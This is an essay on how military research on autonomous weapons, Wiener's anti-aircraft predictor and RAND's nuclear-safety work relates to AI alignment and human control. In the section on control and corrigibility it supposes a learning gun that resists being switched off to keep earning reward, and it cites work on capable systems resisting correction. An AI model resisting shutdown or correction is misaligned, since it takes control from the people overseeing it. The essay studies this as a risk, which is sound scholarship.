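# How military research shaped ideas of machine autonomy and human control

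## What autonomy, control and alignment mean

Armed forces have built machines that act on their own since the Second World War, and for almost as long they have paid researchers to work out how people can stay in charge of them. AI alignment, the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, is a younger field, and most of its technical work dates from this century. Researchers in both fields worry, for example, about machines that act faster than a person can follow and supervisors who trust a machine too much. It is easy to misjudge how much alignment research took from the military work, because researchers in the two fields do not always mean the same things by "autonomy" and "control".

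The Phalanx, a radar-guided, rapid-firing gun on American warships, illustrates these terms. It is the last defence against missiles that have got past all the others. According to the U.S. Navy, it can autonomously search for, detect, evaluate and track threats, fire at them, and check whether it has destroyed them. The Navy wanted a response faster than human reactions allow because an incoming missile may be seconds from impact, according to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025). If the crew had to approve every burst, they might respond too late to save the ship.

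### Autonomy

In its simplest sense, autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without further human input. A machine can be autonomous in some functions but not others. A gun, for example, can track a missile by itself and still wait for a person before it fires. Military policy therefore focuses on particular functions, above all selecting and engaging targets. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets US policy here, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can do both without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that the directive's categories rest mainly on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. The Phalanx on its automatic setting therefore counts as an autonomous weapon, although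 it entered service around 1980 and is not advanced AI.

Other definitions classify the same gun differently. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published two large studies of autonomy four years apart. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) defines autonomy as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". The Phalanx easily meets that definition. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) classifies a machine that follows prescriptive rules without deviation as merely automated. An autonomous machine has to put together and choose among different courses of action, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The Phalanx would probably not qualify, because it fires at whatever meets fixed criteria of speed and heading. Neither definition is mistaken, since the board was drawing the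 line for a different purpose in each study.

The 2012 task force also stressed that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, and that the software sets limits on what they have delegated to the computer. It therefore assumed that people decide how much autonomy a machine has. Much of alignment research is about what happens if that assumption is wrong.

### In, on and out of the loop

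The term "the loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. When a person is part of such a cycle, there is a human in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA. Pedelty used only two categories, systems with a human in the loop and systems without one. Later writers added a category in between.

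With a human in the loop, the gun tracks the missile and holds fire until an operator approves. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A human out of the loop can neither approve nor stop the shot in time. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer RTX, describes control stations on a recent version of the Phalanx that let operators track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages it. The same hardware can therefore serve with a person approving shots or only supervising them, so the terms describe how a crew uses the gun as much as the gun itself.

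The Congressional Research Service matches the three positions to the directive's categories: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have a human out of the loop. The term "autonomous" causes a lot of confusion because the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes the operator-supervised kind, so the term does not imply in US policy that nobody can intervene. The Pentagon also has not made "human in the loop" a legal requirement for itself. Before the 2023 revision, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase never appears in the department's policy.

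DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, would drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether. His main complaint is that a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes switching the system on and steering, but is on the loop, watching, if it covers only the regulation of speed and distance. Similarly, a captain who orders the gun set to automatic at the start of a watch is in the loop if the loop runs from that order to the shot, but out of it if the loop covers only the few seconds of the engagement. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general whom DiNapoli cites, takes the narrow view that someone who only gives the initial order is out of the loop.

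DiNapoli also objects that the loop sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement, which seems the more serious problem. An operator with a stop button and three seconds to use it formally counts as on the loop. Whether the operator can intervene effectively in that time depends on the display, the training and whatever else is happening in the room.

### Three questions about control

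When people ask whether a machine is under control, they may be asking about command, about supervision or about the machine's goals.

Lawyers and admirals mostly ask whether a commander can direct the force and answer for it afterwards. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Courts developed the doctrine for human subordinates. A gun cannot commit a crime, so if a Phalanx shot down an airliner, investigators would ask who switched the gun to automatic, in what waters, and what that person knew about the traffic overhead. Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge of the Royal Air Force, whom DiNapoli quotes, held that the human at the end of the chain is legally expected to make the last assessment. When the gun is on automatic, nobody assesses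 the particular missile. The human judgment came earlier, when someone decided that the setting was acceptable in those conditions. US policy allows this. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the human judgment is further removed from the shot. Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks and carry out an unlawful strike, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target bears command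 responsibility, or how a court would assign it. The ship's gun is an easier case because it defends one ship against objects flying at it.

Engineers tend to ask whether an operator can keep a process within bounds. The relevant notion is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it work and steps in when needed, while the machine makes the moment-to-moment corrections. For the gun, the bounds might be the arc of sky it may fire into and the kinds of track it may treat as hostile. The Department of Defense requires something similar of every weapon under the directive. Each must complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or get further input from the operator. Supervision usually fails because the operator doesn't know what is happening, perhaps from misreading the screen, or finds out too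 late. This can happen even if the machine has no aims of its own.

Alignment researchers ask whether a system's goals are the ones its designers intended. The Phalanx applies criteria for identifying threats, but it has no goals in any demanding sense. If the criteria are wrong, the gun may treat a friendly helicopter as a threat. A crew that discovers the error can still switch the gun off and fix it without any interference from it.

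If engineers replaced its software with a learning system and trained it by awarding a point for every missile destroyed, the system would earn nothing while switched off. If it could plan, and its model of the world included the crew and the switch, staying on would be a way to earn more points, whatever the engineers intended. *Human Control* (2023) describes this worry more generally. A system's long-term objective is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps pursuing it, so some systems have an incentive to keep their objectives, and more capable ones may resist correction.

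Corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off, would prevent this. The standard definition comes from Soares and colleagues in 2015. As *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes it, a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases the 2015 list of conditions, under which the system must shut down when asked and have no incentive to prevent shutdown or cause it. The last condition rules out making the learning gun accept shutdown by rewarding it heavily for being off, since it might then misbehave to get someone to switch it off.

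Corrigibility differs from alignment because a system could accept repair even if its goal were wrong, or refuse every later change even if its goal were exactly right. *Core Safety Values* presents corrigibility as appealing partly because engineers might achieve it without first writing down the whole of human morality.

A machine can be under control in one of these ways and not in another. A captain may have lawfully ordered the gun to automatic and be ready to answer for it, even though no operator could have stopped a bad shot in time. On another ship, the operator can halt the gun at any moment, but nobody can establish who authorised the setting. The learning gun could stay within every bound throughout its trials and still have a goal its designers never intended, because the intended and unintended goals may lead to the same behaviour during trials. Operators could watch it closely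 without learning which goal it had. Even good methods for supervising machines therefore do not automatically work for alignment.

### The institutions

Four American institutions recur in this history. RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the Army Air Forces and became an independent non-profit organisation in 1948. It produces studies, mostly for government clients, and its analysts take their ways of thinking with them when they move to universities, government or companies. The Office of Naval Research, also founded in 1946, gives grants to university scientists, often for basic research not tied to a weapon. Its ideas spread through the papers and students that its grants support.

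The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) dates from 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It hires universities and companies to pursue ambitious technical goals, under programme managers who typically serve only a few years. Even if a programme fails to deliver its machine, it can leave a few hundred people who know how to work on the problem.

The Defense Science Board had no research budget of this kind. It had advised the Defense Department since the late 1950s, according to Zenko's *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, and its reports carried a notice that they did not necessarily represent the department's official position. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth directed its merger with a younger panel, the Defense Innovation Board, as the Department of War announced in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026).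 (Department of War has been the Defense Department's secondary name since September 2025.) The department has since established the combined board and announced 33 appointments to it.

The Pentagon sometimes turns advice from such boards into rules. The Defense Innovation Board proposed ethical principles for AI, the Pentagon adopted them in February 2020, and the 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to comply with them. However, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention the principles, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

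### What counts as influence

Three kinds of evidence can show that an idea passed between military research and alignment research: a citation, a person who worked in both fields, or funding from one for work in the other. Any one of these makes the transfer documented, while a similarity without any of them, however striking, is only a similarity.

Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to check. In 2016, the Defense Science Board wrote that no machine and no person is truly autonomous in the strict sense. Its footnote to a 2013 article on the myths of autonomous systems, by Jeffrey Bradshaw and three other researchers, documents a transfer into a Pentagon study. But a citation proves only that the writers knew of a work, not that it changed their minds. Shared personnel are better evidence that skills and a general outlook were passed on than that any single idea was. Funding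 shows that a sponsor made some research possible, but not that the sponsor shaped the conclusions, and sponsors often did not try to when they gave grants for basic science.

The test can also miss influence, because some military research is secret and researchers pick up ideas in conversation without recording where they came from. Without a written record, influence is unproven but still possible.

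The Defense Science Board's first autonomy study came out in July 2012, and the Pentagon issued the first version of its weapons directive that November. The study may have influenced the directive, but the dates alone are not enough to show that it did.

A shared word is even weaker evidence. Military engineers and AI researchers both inherited "control" and "loop" from control engineering, so their use of the same words shows at most a common source, and sometimes not even that. DiNapoli quotes Lakshmi Raman, who directs AI work at the CIA, on keeping a human in the loop "to ensure that our AI aligns with our mission". Raman was using "aligns" in its ordinary sense to talk about an agency following its own rules, so the remark is no evidence that the CIA had taken up alignment theory.

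Two groups can also arrive at similar ideas in different words. One of the Pentagon's 2020 principles is that AI should be "governable", which includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This closely resembles corrigibility, but the Pentagon was asking engineers to build an off switch that works, while Soares and colleagues were asking whether a system would have a reason to stop people from using the switch. They published five years before the Pentagon adopted its principle, so they cannot have borrowed from it, and the resemblance alone is no reason to think the Pentagon borrowed from them.

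## Norbert Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor and his warning about machine purposes

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent the early 1940s trying to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Alignment researchers still quote his 1960 warning about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. His work therefore links a weapons project to alignment research, though less closely than it first appears.

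### The gunner's problem

A heavy anti-aircraft shell took about 20 seconds to reach a high-flying bomber. An aircraft flying at 150 metres per second travelled 3 kilometres in that time, so the gunner had to aim that far ahead of it. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, counted a burst within 40 yards (about 37 metres) of the aircraft as a hit, which allowed an error of little more than one per cent of the distance flown.

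Most predictors, the machines that worked out where to aim, assumed that the aircraft would fly in a straight line. Even a pilot trying to fly straight deviates slightly, and small deviations matter a great deal when the shell takes 20 seconds to arrive. An aircraft with a steady sideways acceleration *a* ends up ½*at*² from its original line after *t* seconds, so over 20 seconds a fiftieth of the acceleration of gravity is enough to carry it clear of the burst. If the shell took only two seconds, the aircraft would need nearly twice the acceleration of gravity to escape.

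Wiener volunteered for war work in September 1940. The National Defense Research Committee, which organised civilian science for the military, funded his work on an anti-aircraft predictor, and the engineer Julian Bigelow joined the project that winter.

### Predicting by statistics

Wiener first tried a circuit that approximated a perfect look-ahead. It predicted straight flight well but overshot enormously whenever the aircraft turned from one straight course to another. A more stable circuit predicted poorly. To find the best compromise, he needed a single measure of error, and he chose the mean squared error, which is the average over time of the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions.

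For a 20-second forecast, Wiener used a weighted sum of the aircraft's latest positions, one second apart:

x̂(t + 20) = w₀x(t) + w₁x(t − 1) + … + w₁₀x(t − 10)

Here x is one coordinate of the aircraft's position, x̂ is the forecast, and the w's are the weights. The best weights minimize the average of [x(t + 20) − x̂(t + 20)]². They depend on the autocorrelation of the flight, which measures how closely the aircraft's movement at one moment is related to its movement some seconds later. Wiener calculated the autocorrelations from a recorded flight, filtered out the quick wobbles that he attributed to tracking errors, and solved a set of linear equations for the weights. The method works only if the statistics of one flight resemble those of the next. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had reached essentially the same theory slightly earlier, as Wiener acknowledged.

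The method does not require knowing why an aircraft moves. The historian Peter Galison explains in an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), that if an aircraft rocked from side to side, Wiener did not care whether its design, its pilot or the wind caused the motion. Wiener treated pilot and aircraft as one servomechanism, a device that uses feedback to correct its own motion, as a self-guided torpedo does.

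Bigelow built an apparatus to imitate such a pilot in the laboratory. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. Bigelow deliberately made the task too hard by having the control set the second spot's speed rather than its position, and by giving the operator a misleading feel of the movement. The operator's errors were still regular enough for a circuit to predict. According to Galison, the science administrators who saw the machine found its forecasts uncanny, though they reached only a few seconds ahead.

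### Why the project ended

The Army's Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board gave Wiener the tracks of two real flights, runs 303 and 304. He calculated the weights for his statistical forecast from run 303 and compared the results with a much simpler rule, the memory-point method, which draws a straight line from the aircraft's position ten seconds earlier through its present position and extends it. On run 303, the statistical forecast was closer 67 per cent of the time but scored only 43 hits to the simple rule's 41. On run 304, with the same weights, it scored 48 hits to the simple rule's 53.

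The statistical method reduced the mean squared error on both runs, though only slightly on the second. But gunners want hits, and Wiener knew that reducing the squared error might not produce more of them. By his criterion, reducing a miss from a mile to 100 yards is a great improvement, although neither shot brings down the aircraft. The committee thought he overstated this, and cited British figures in which some damaging bursts were more than 400 feet away. Wiener had settled for squared error because he could not find a manageable way to do the mathematics with hits. The predictor was a small example of the problem he would describe in 1960, in which a machine is built to pursue a substitute for what its makers want. Wiener did not mention the predictor in the 1960 paper, so the parallel is not evidence that one led to the other.

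Wiener blamed the failure mainly on the pilot, who might well change course, deliberately or not, during the shell's 20 seconds of flight. In January 1943 he reported on another attempt, which used statistics only to correct the errors of a memory-point forecast. It scored 72 hits over the two runs, against 77 for the ten-second rule by itself. He could easily find a method that did better on one run or the other, but not on both. A sound design would need data from dozens and probably hundreds of flights, and he did not expect it to make much difference in the current war. He recommended that the armed services study the matter in their long-term programme, and thought engineers should concentrate for the time being on making predictors quicker to produce and simpler to use.

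A system with cruder assumptions did succeed. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, describes the M-9, a Bell Labs gun director that the Army paired with an automatic tracking radar. It worked best against targets that flew straight and level, and bomber crews soon learned to avoid flying that way. The V-1 flying bombs that Germany launched at London in 1944 did fly straight and level, because they had no pilot. Between 17 July and 31 August the automated guns destroyed 1,286 of them, 55 per cent of all those shot down. Shells with a small radar fuse that set them off near the target contributed to the result.

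### Did the predictor make people into components?

In a 1943 paper, Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth defined behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal. By this definition, a torpedo that keeps correcting its course towards a ship is purposeful even if no one is inside steering it. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that almost anything would qualify, including a loaded roulette wheel. Wiener and a colleague agreed that the wheel would qualify but replied that it is passive, whereas a guided missile actively corrects its course.

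Wiener extended these ideas in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, which named a new field, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, after the Greek word for a steersman. Galison argued in a 1994 article, also called "The Ontology of the Enemy", that this outlook grew out of the predictor. Wiener could not talk to the enemy pilot, so he modelled the pilot from outside, as a relation between inputs and outputs. He then applied the same analysis to the Allied gunner, who also had reaction times and characteristic errors. "Ally and enemy begin to resemble each other," Galison said in the interview. Wiener eventually described human intention in general as a kind of feedback. Galison cautions that people who borrow cybernetics for other purposes also take on some of its military way of organizing the world.

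In the reports from 1942 and 1943, the experimenters set the circuit in Bigelow's apparatus from the statistics of previous runs, and Wiener tested weights from run 303 on run 304. This preset circuit impressed the visitors by predicting the behavior of a person in a laboratory. The reports do not entirely fit Galison's account of a machine that learned a particular pilot's habits during the flight in progress.

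Mindell objects more broadly that Wiener rarely cited earlier work on feedback engineering, which Mindell traces to the Sperry Company, Bell Labs, MIT and the Navy's contractors between 1916 and 1940. Other wartime engineers also treated people as parts of a machine. In 1945 Ivan Getting of MIT's Radiation Laboratory urged the Navy to automate its guns because human operators guessed wrong, reacted slowly and succumbed to "battle fever". Mindell likens the operators in Getting's designs to "human servomechanisms". George Philbrick, who also worked on fire control, wrote that people carry out "alignment processes" all the time. He meant that they line things up and correct the error, and the phrase has no connection with AI alignment.

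Mindell's evidence supports Galison's view that fire control made the human operator a component. But it also suggests that Wiener's predictor does not deserve the main credit, since engineers who had to build working guns were treating operators the same way. Galison partly acknowledges this, noting that thousands of engineers came out of the war with experience of feedback systems and would have understood Wiener immediately.

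### Refusing military work

In January 1947 *The Atlantic Monthly* published Wiener's letter "A Scientist Rebels". A researcher working on guided missiles had asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the National Defense Research Committee. Wiener refused and said that he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of militarists. Four years earlier he had recommended that the armed services continue his line of research.

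The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in a chapter that Schultz (1999) posted to a mailing list, writes that Wiener announced his opposition to nuclear weapons after the war and did no further military research. He kept writing about the dangers, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his 1956 autobiography, where he describes deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about what the new machines might do.

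### The two arguments of 1960

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a paper in *Science*, by rejecting the popular reassurance that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, so people can always step in. His counterexample was an IBM program that learned to play checkers. It adjusted the weight it gave to various features of the board based on which games it had won, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat its programmer.

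One of Wiener's two arguments is that a machine pursues the goal people give it, which may not be the goal they have in mind. He compared this to stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener's military example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive.

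Wiener's other argument is that people may learn too late that they should stop a machine. They control it by observing what it does and correcting it, so they need timely information as well as a means of stopping it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense what position their bodies are in. With a fast machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This applies directly to an operator who has three seconds to use a stop button. It can also apply to slower machines. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt after finding out six months too late that the bottles will not sell.

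Wiener combined the two arguments in the sentence that later writers quote. He warned that if people use a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably for them to interfere effectively, they should make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. His warning concerns the combination of the two problems, because a wrong purpose does limited harm if people can notice and correct it in time, and a machine that nobody can stop is less worrying if its purpose is right.

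Wiener was less clear about whether a machine might resist correction. He compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But he did not explain why a machine would work against the people in charge of it. In his worked examples, those people fail to stop the machine because they lack information, not because it obstructs them. Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues defined it in 2015, concerns whether a machine obstructs attempts to correct it.

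### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a reply in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people have put into it. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

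Samuel was right that Wiener sometimes made the machines sound more independent than they were. The checkers program found its own weighting of the features, but the features came from a fixed list and its only goal was to win at checkers. It surprised people only in how it pursued that goal. Wiener's claim that such programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers is true only in the sense that the makers cannot foresee or match their play.

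Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's argument about purposes, however, which does not require a machine to have a will. Under Wiener's 1943 definition, a torpedo already has a purpose. The magic in his stories is dangerous because it follows instructions exactly. The same problem can arise under Samuel's own account, since the intentions a programmer specifies in advance may differ from what the programmer wants, and the "subsidiary intentions" derived from them would contain the same mistake. The war-game machine could do exactly what its programmers told it and still destroy the country. Samuel's point that everything originates with the programmer helps settle who is responsible, but does not make the outcome safer. It also fits modern AI systems less well, because much of their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

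Wiener thought the danger lay partly with people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called it "essentially intellectual laziness" on the part of people who do not understand what machines can and cannot do.

Samuel (1962) held to his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, describing the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* on an essay Wiener had written in 1952, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. This was a fair judgement on the computers of the intervening years, few of which had the combination of learning, speed and freedom from correction that worried Wiener. But twenty uneventful years were little guide to more capable machines, and Samuel himself pointed out in the same comments that Wiener had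 been complacent in 1952 because he had not foreseen how far computers would improve.

### How alignment researchers took up the warning

Wiener's warning passed into AI alignment research, most clearly through citations by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues opened a paper on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" with Wiener's sentence, and called it one of the earliest explanations of what goes wrong when a powerful system has an incorrect objective. Russell quoted the sentence again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and took the title of an essay, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from it.

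Russell and his colleagues quoted Wiener's warning without the middle of the sentence, on action too fast and irrevocable to stop, which shifts the emphasis to the machine's purpose. They also drew a different practical conclusion from it. Wiener advised people to be quite sure of the purpose before starting the machine, but Russell doubts that anyone can be, and proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. In a later model, the off-switch game, the same group examined when such a machine would let a person turn it off.

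Others seem to have read Wiener after reaching similar ideas independently. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, a reader describes being "struck by the strong overlap" between the 1960 paper and the forum's own discussions of AI risk. The reader's surprise suggests that those discussions did not start with the paper, at least as far as this reader knew.

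The warning is harder to trace to military research. Wiener published it 13 years after he refused to help with missiles, and he drew his examples from checkers, folklore and an imaginary war machine, not from his work on guns. His account of human control as a feedback process does use the engineering ideas he had applied to pilots and gunners, but the argument about purposes, which Russell took up, does not visibly draw on the predictor.

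## RAND's work on nuclear accidents and on loss of control of AI

Wiener's most alarming example in 1960 was a machine that decided when to launch a nuclear attack. No country had such a machine, but the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, and analysts at RAND had already asked how one of them might go off by accident or without permission. RAND led much of the early American thinking about nuclear strategy, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). RAND now also studies how people might lose control of AI. The two bodies of work are about sixty years apart, and the fact that both came from RAND does not show that the earlier one led to the later one.

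### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, sets out the basic requirement that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it and must never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) on civilian control of US nuclear weapons, called this the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan thinks that it meant asking military commands "to do the impossible" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

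Preventing unauthorized use of nuclear weapons conflicts with ensuring that they work when ordered, because most safeguards can also block authorized use. A lock that keeps a madman from using a bomb may also stop a crew with a valid order if the code does not reach them.

The problem became harder in the late 1950s. In older bombs, the nuclear material sat in a separate capsule, which a crew or a mechanism inserted before use. From 1957, the armed forces received "sealed-pit" weapons, which held everything needed for a nuclear explosion. Meanwhile, the Strategic Air Command had begun to keep some of its long-range bombers fuelled, loaded and ready to go around the clock. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a retired safety engineer, quotes a standard paragraph that an Air Force safety group put into its studies from January 1958.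 According to that paragraph, anyone who knew a warhead's circuits and had "a handful of equipment", a little time and the intent could detonate it. The group concluded that guards and fences were the main protection.

### Bombers that turn back

Positive control allowed the Strategic Air Command to get bombers off the ground quickly without committing them to an attack. Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND had proposed the idea in 1956, under the name "fail-safe". When warned of an attack, a commander could order the bombers to take off. The crews flew towards their targets to a set point outside Soviet territory. They turned back there unless they received a further order, so a bomber whose radio had failed would also turn back. The order came as a coded message, which more than one crew member had to check before the aircraft went on.

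Requiring the President's order made it harder to guarantee that nuclear weapons would "always" be used when he wanted to retaliate, because an enemy might destroy headquarters or jam the radios. Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use the weapons if they could not reach him. This made retaliation more certain but also gave more people the power to start a nuclear war.

Positive control also depends on being able to recall the weapon, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The economist Thomas Schelling, formerly of RAND, argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) for forces that could survive an attack. A country with such forces has time to check whether a warning is real. In November 1961 the Strategic Air Command received a warning. Its commander later said he had not alerted the President because he suspected a signal failure, according to a press report that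 Goldstein and Miller reprint in *Accidental War*. He was right, but he needed time to confirm it.

### Two people and a code

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the controls that launch one. In a Minuteman missile control centre, both officers compare the launch order with a sealed code. The code is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. They then turn two keys at the same moment, in keyholes too far apart for one person to reach both. Stevens describes a similar safeguard on bombers, a "War-Peace Switch" introduced in 1959, with which a second crew member had to confirm the intention to release a bomb.

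The rule's benefit depends on whether the two people would fail independently. Suppose each has a one in 10,000 chance of attempting an unauthorised launch in a given year. If their actions are independent, the chance that both attempt it that year is one in 100 million. If one can persuade or threaten the other, that chance could be nearly as high as one in 10,000.

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in December 1960 were shocked by how little prevented allied forces from using American bombs. At one airfield, a foreign pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with usable nuclear weapons, and the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was on the tour. Engineers at Sandia, which was responsible for the non-nuclear parts of the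 weapons, had recently shown him a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. Agnew realized that such a switch could keep a bomb unusable until Washington released the code.

To open an early PAL, a two-person team plugged a decoder into the weapon and entered a four-digit code. Each person knew only half of the code. The switch then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock the arming circuits, so an ally could have a bomb on its aircraft without being able to detonate it. Designers later buried the lock deep in the weapon, limited the number of guesses, and made the weapon disable itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

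The armed services disliked the proposed locks, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. According to Stevens, the services insisted on changing the locks' name from "Prescribed" to "Permissive" Action Link. Kennedy ordered them for all US nuclear weapons supporting NATO in June 1962. Installation was slow, and in 1974 the Secretary of Defense discovered that many of the smaller weapons still had none. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later said that the Air Force had set the unlocking code for those missiles to eight zeros so that it could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

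### The 1958 study

*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) had recommended locks of this kind before Agnew's tour. Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, wrote the study with Gerald Aronson, a psychiatrist, and Albert Madansky, a statistician. They considered mechanical failure, human error, and the possibility that someone with access to a weapon would set it off on purpose. Iklé went to Sandia to look at the safety hardware. Aronson studied the kinds of mental illness that might lead a person to set off a weapon. Madansky concluded that the lack of any accidental or unauthorized detonation so far should not give anyone much comfort.

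To address this range of causes, the study recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls, that the weapons have coded locks, and that environmental sensors be used more widely. These sensors keep a warhead's circuits open until it has been through something that happens only in real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. They guard mainly against mistakes, and Sandia's engineers nicknamed them "goofproofers". Stevens recalls that the Air Force replied that it had no "goof off" personnel.

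Iklé was sure that the study mattered. In a recollection quoted in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), he says that General Curtis LeMay heard of the work and ordered the Air Force to carry out all its recommendations. Stevens more cautiously credits the study with helping to create the Human Reliability Program, which screens people in sensitive nuclear jobs, and with "perhaps the first conceptualization" of the PAL. But he traces the device itself to Sandia's switch and Agnew's tour. The services' resistance to locks in 1961 is also hard to reconcile with Iklé's story. Iklé probably deserves credit for describing the lock early, but less for getting it into the weapons.

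### What a clean record proves

Madansky's part of the study has lasted best, because it applies to any disaster that has not happened yet. Suppose crews have moved, loaded or serviced nuclear weapons 10,000 times without an accidental detonation. Let *p* be the chance of one in each operation, and assume that it is the same every time. The chance of getting through all 10,000 safely is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would still turn up one time in twenty:

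(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0003

The record is therefore compatible with a rate of about 3 accidents in 10,000 operations. At that rate, the crews should expect 15 accidents in their next 50,000 operations. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, because the record is also compatible with a rate of one in a billion. To lower the limit to one in a million by the same method, the crews would need about 3 million operations without an accident.

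Madansky used Bayesian statistics, in which a person assigns a probability to each possible accident rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Someone who starts by treating every rate as equally likely, and then sees 10,000 safe operations, should still put the chance of at least one accident in the next 50,000 at about 83 per cent. Few people who understood the weapons would start out so pessimistic. But someone who starts out certain that an accident is impossible will learn nothing from safe operations, because they have no doubt to reduce.

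The calculation also makes the safety record look more reassuring than it is, because it assumes that future operations will resemble past ones. A safe decade with separate nuclear capsules is weak evidence that sealed-pit bombs will be safe on aircraft at constant readiness.

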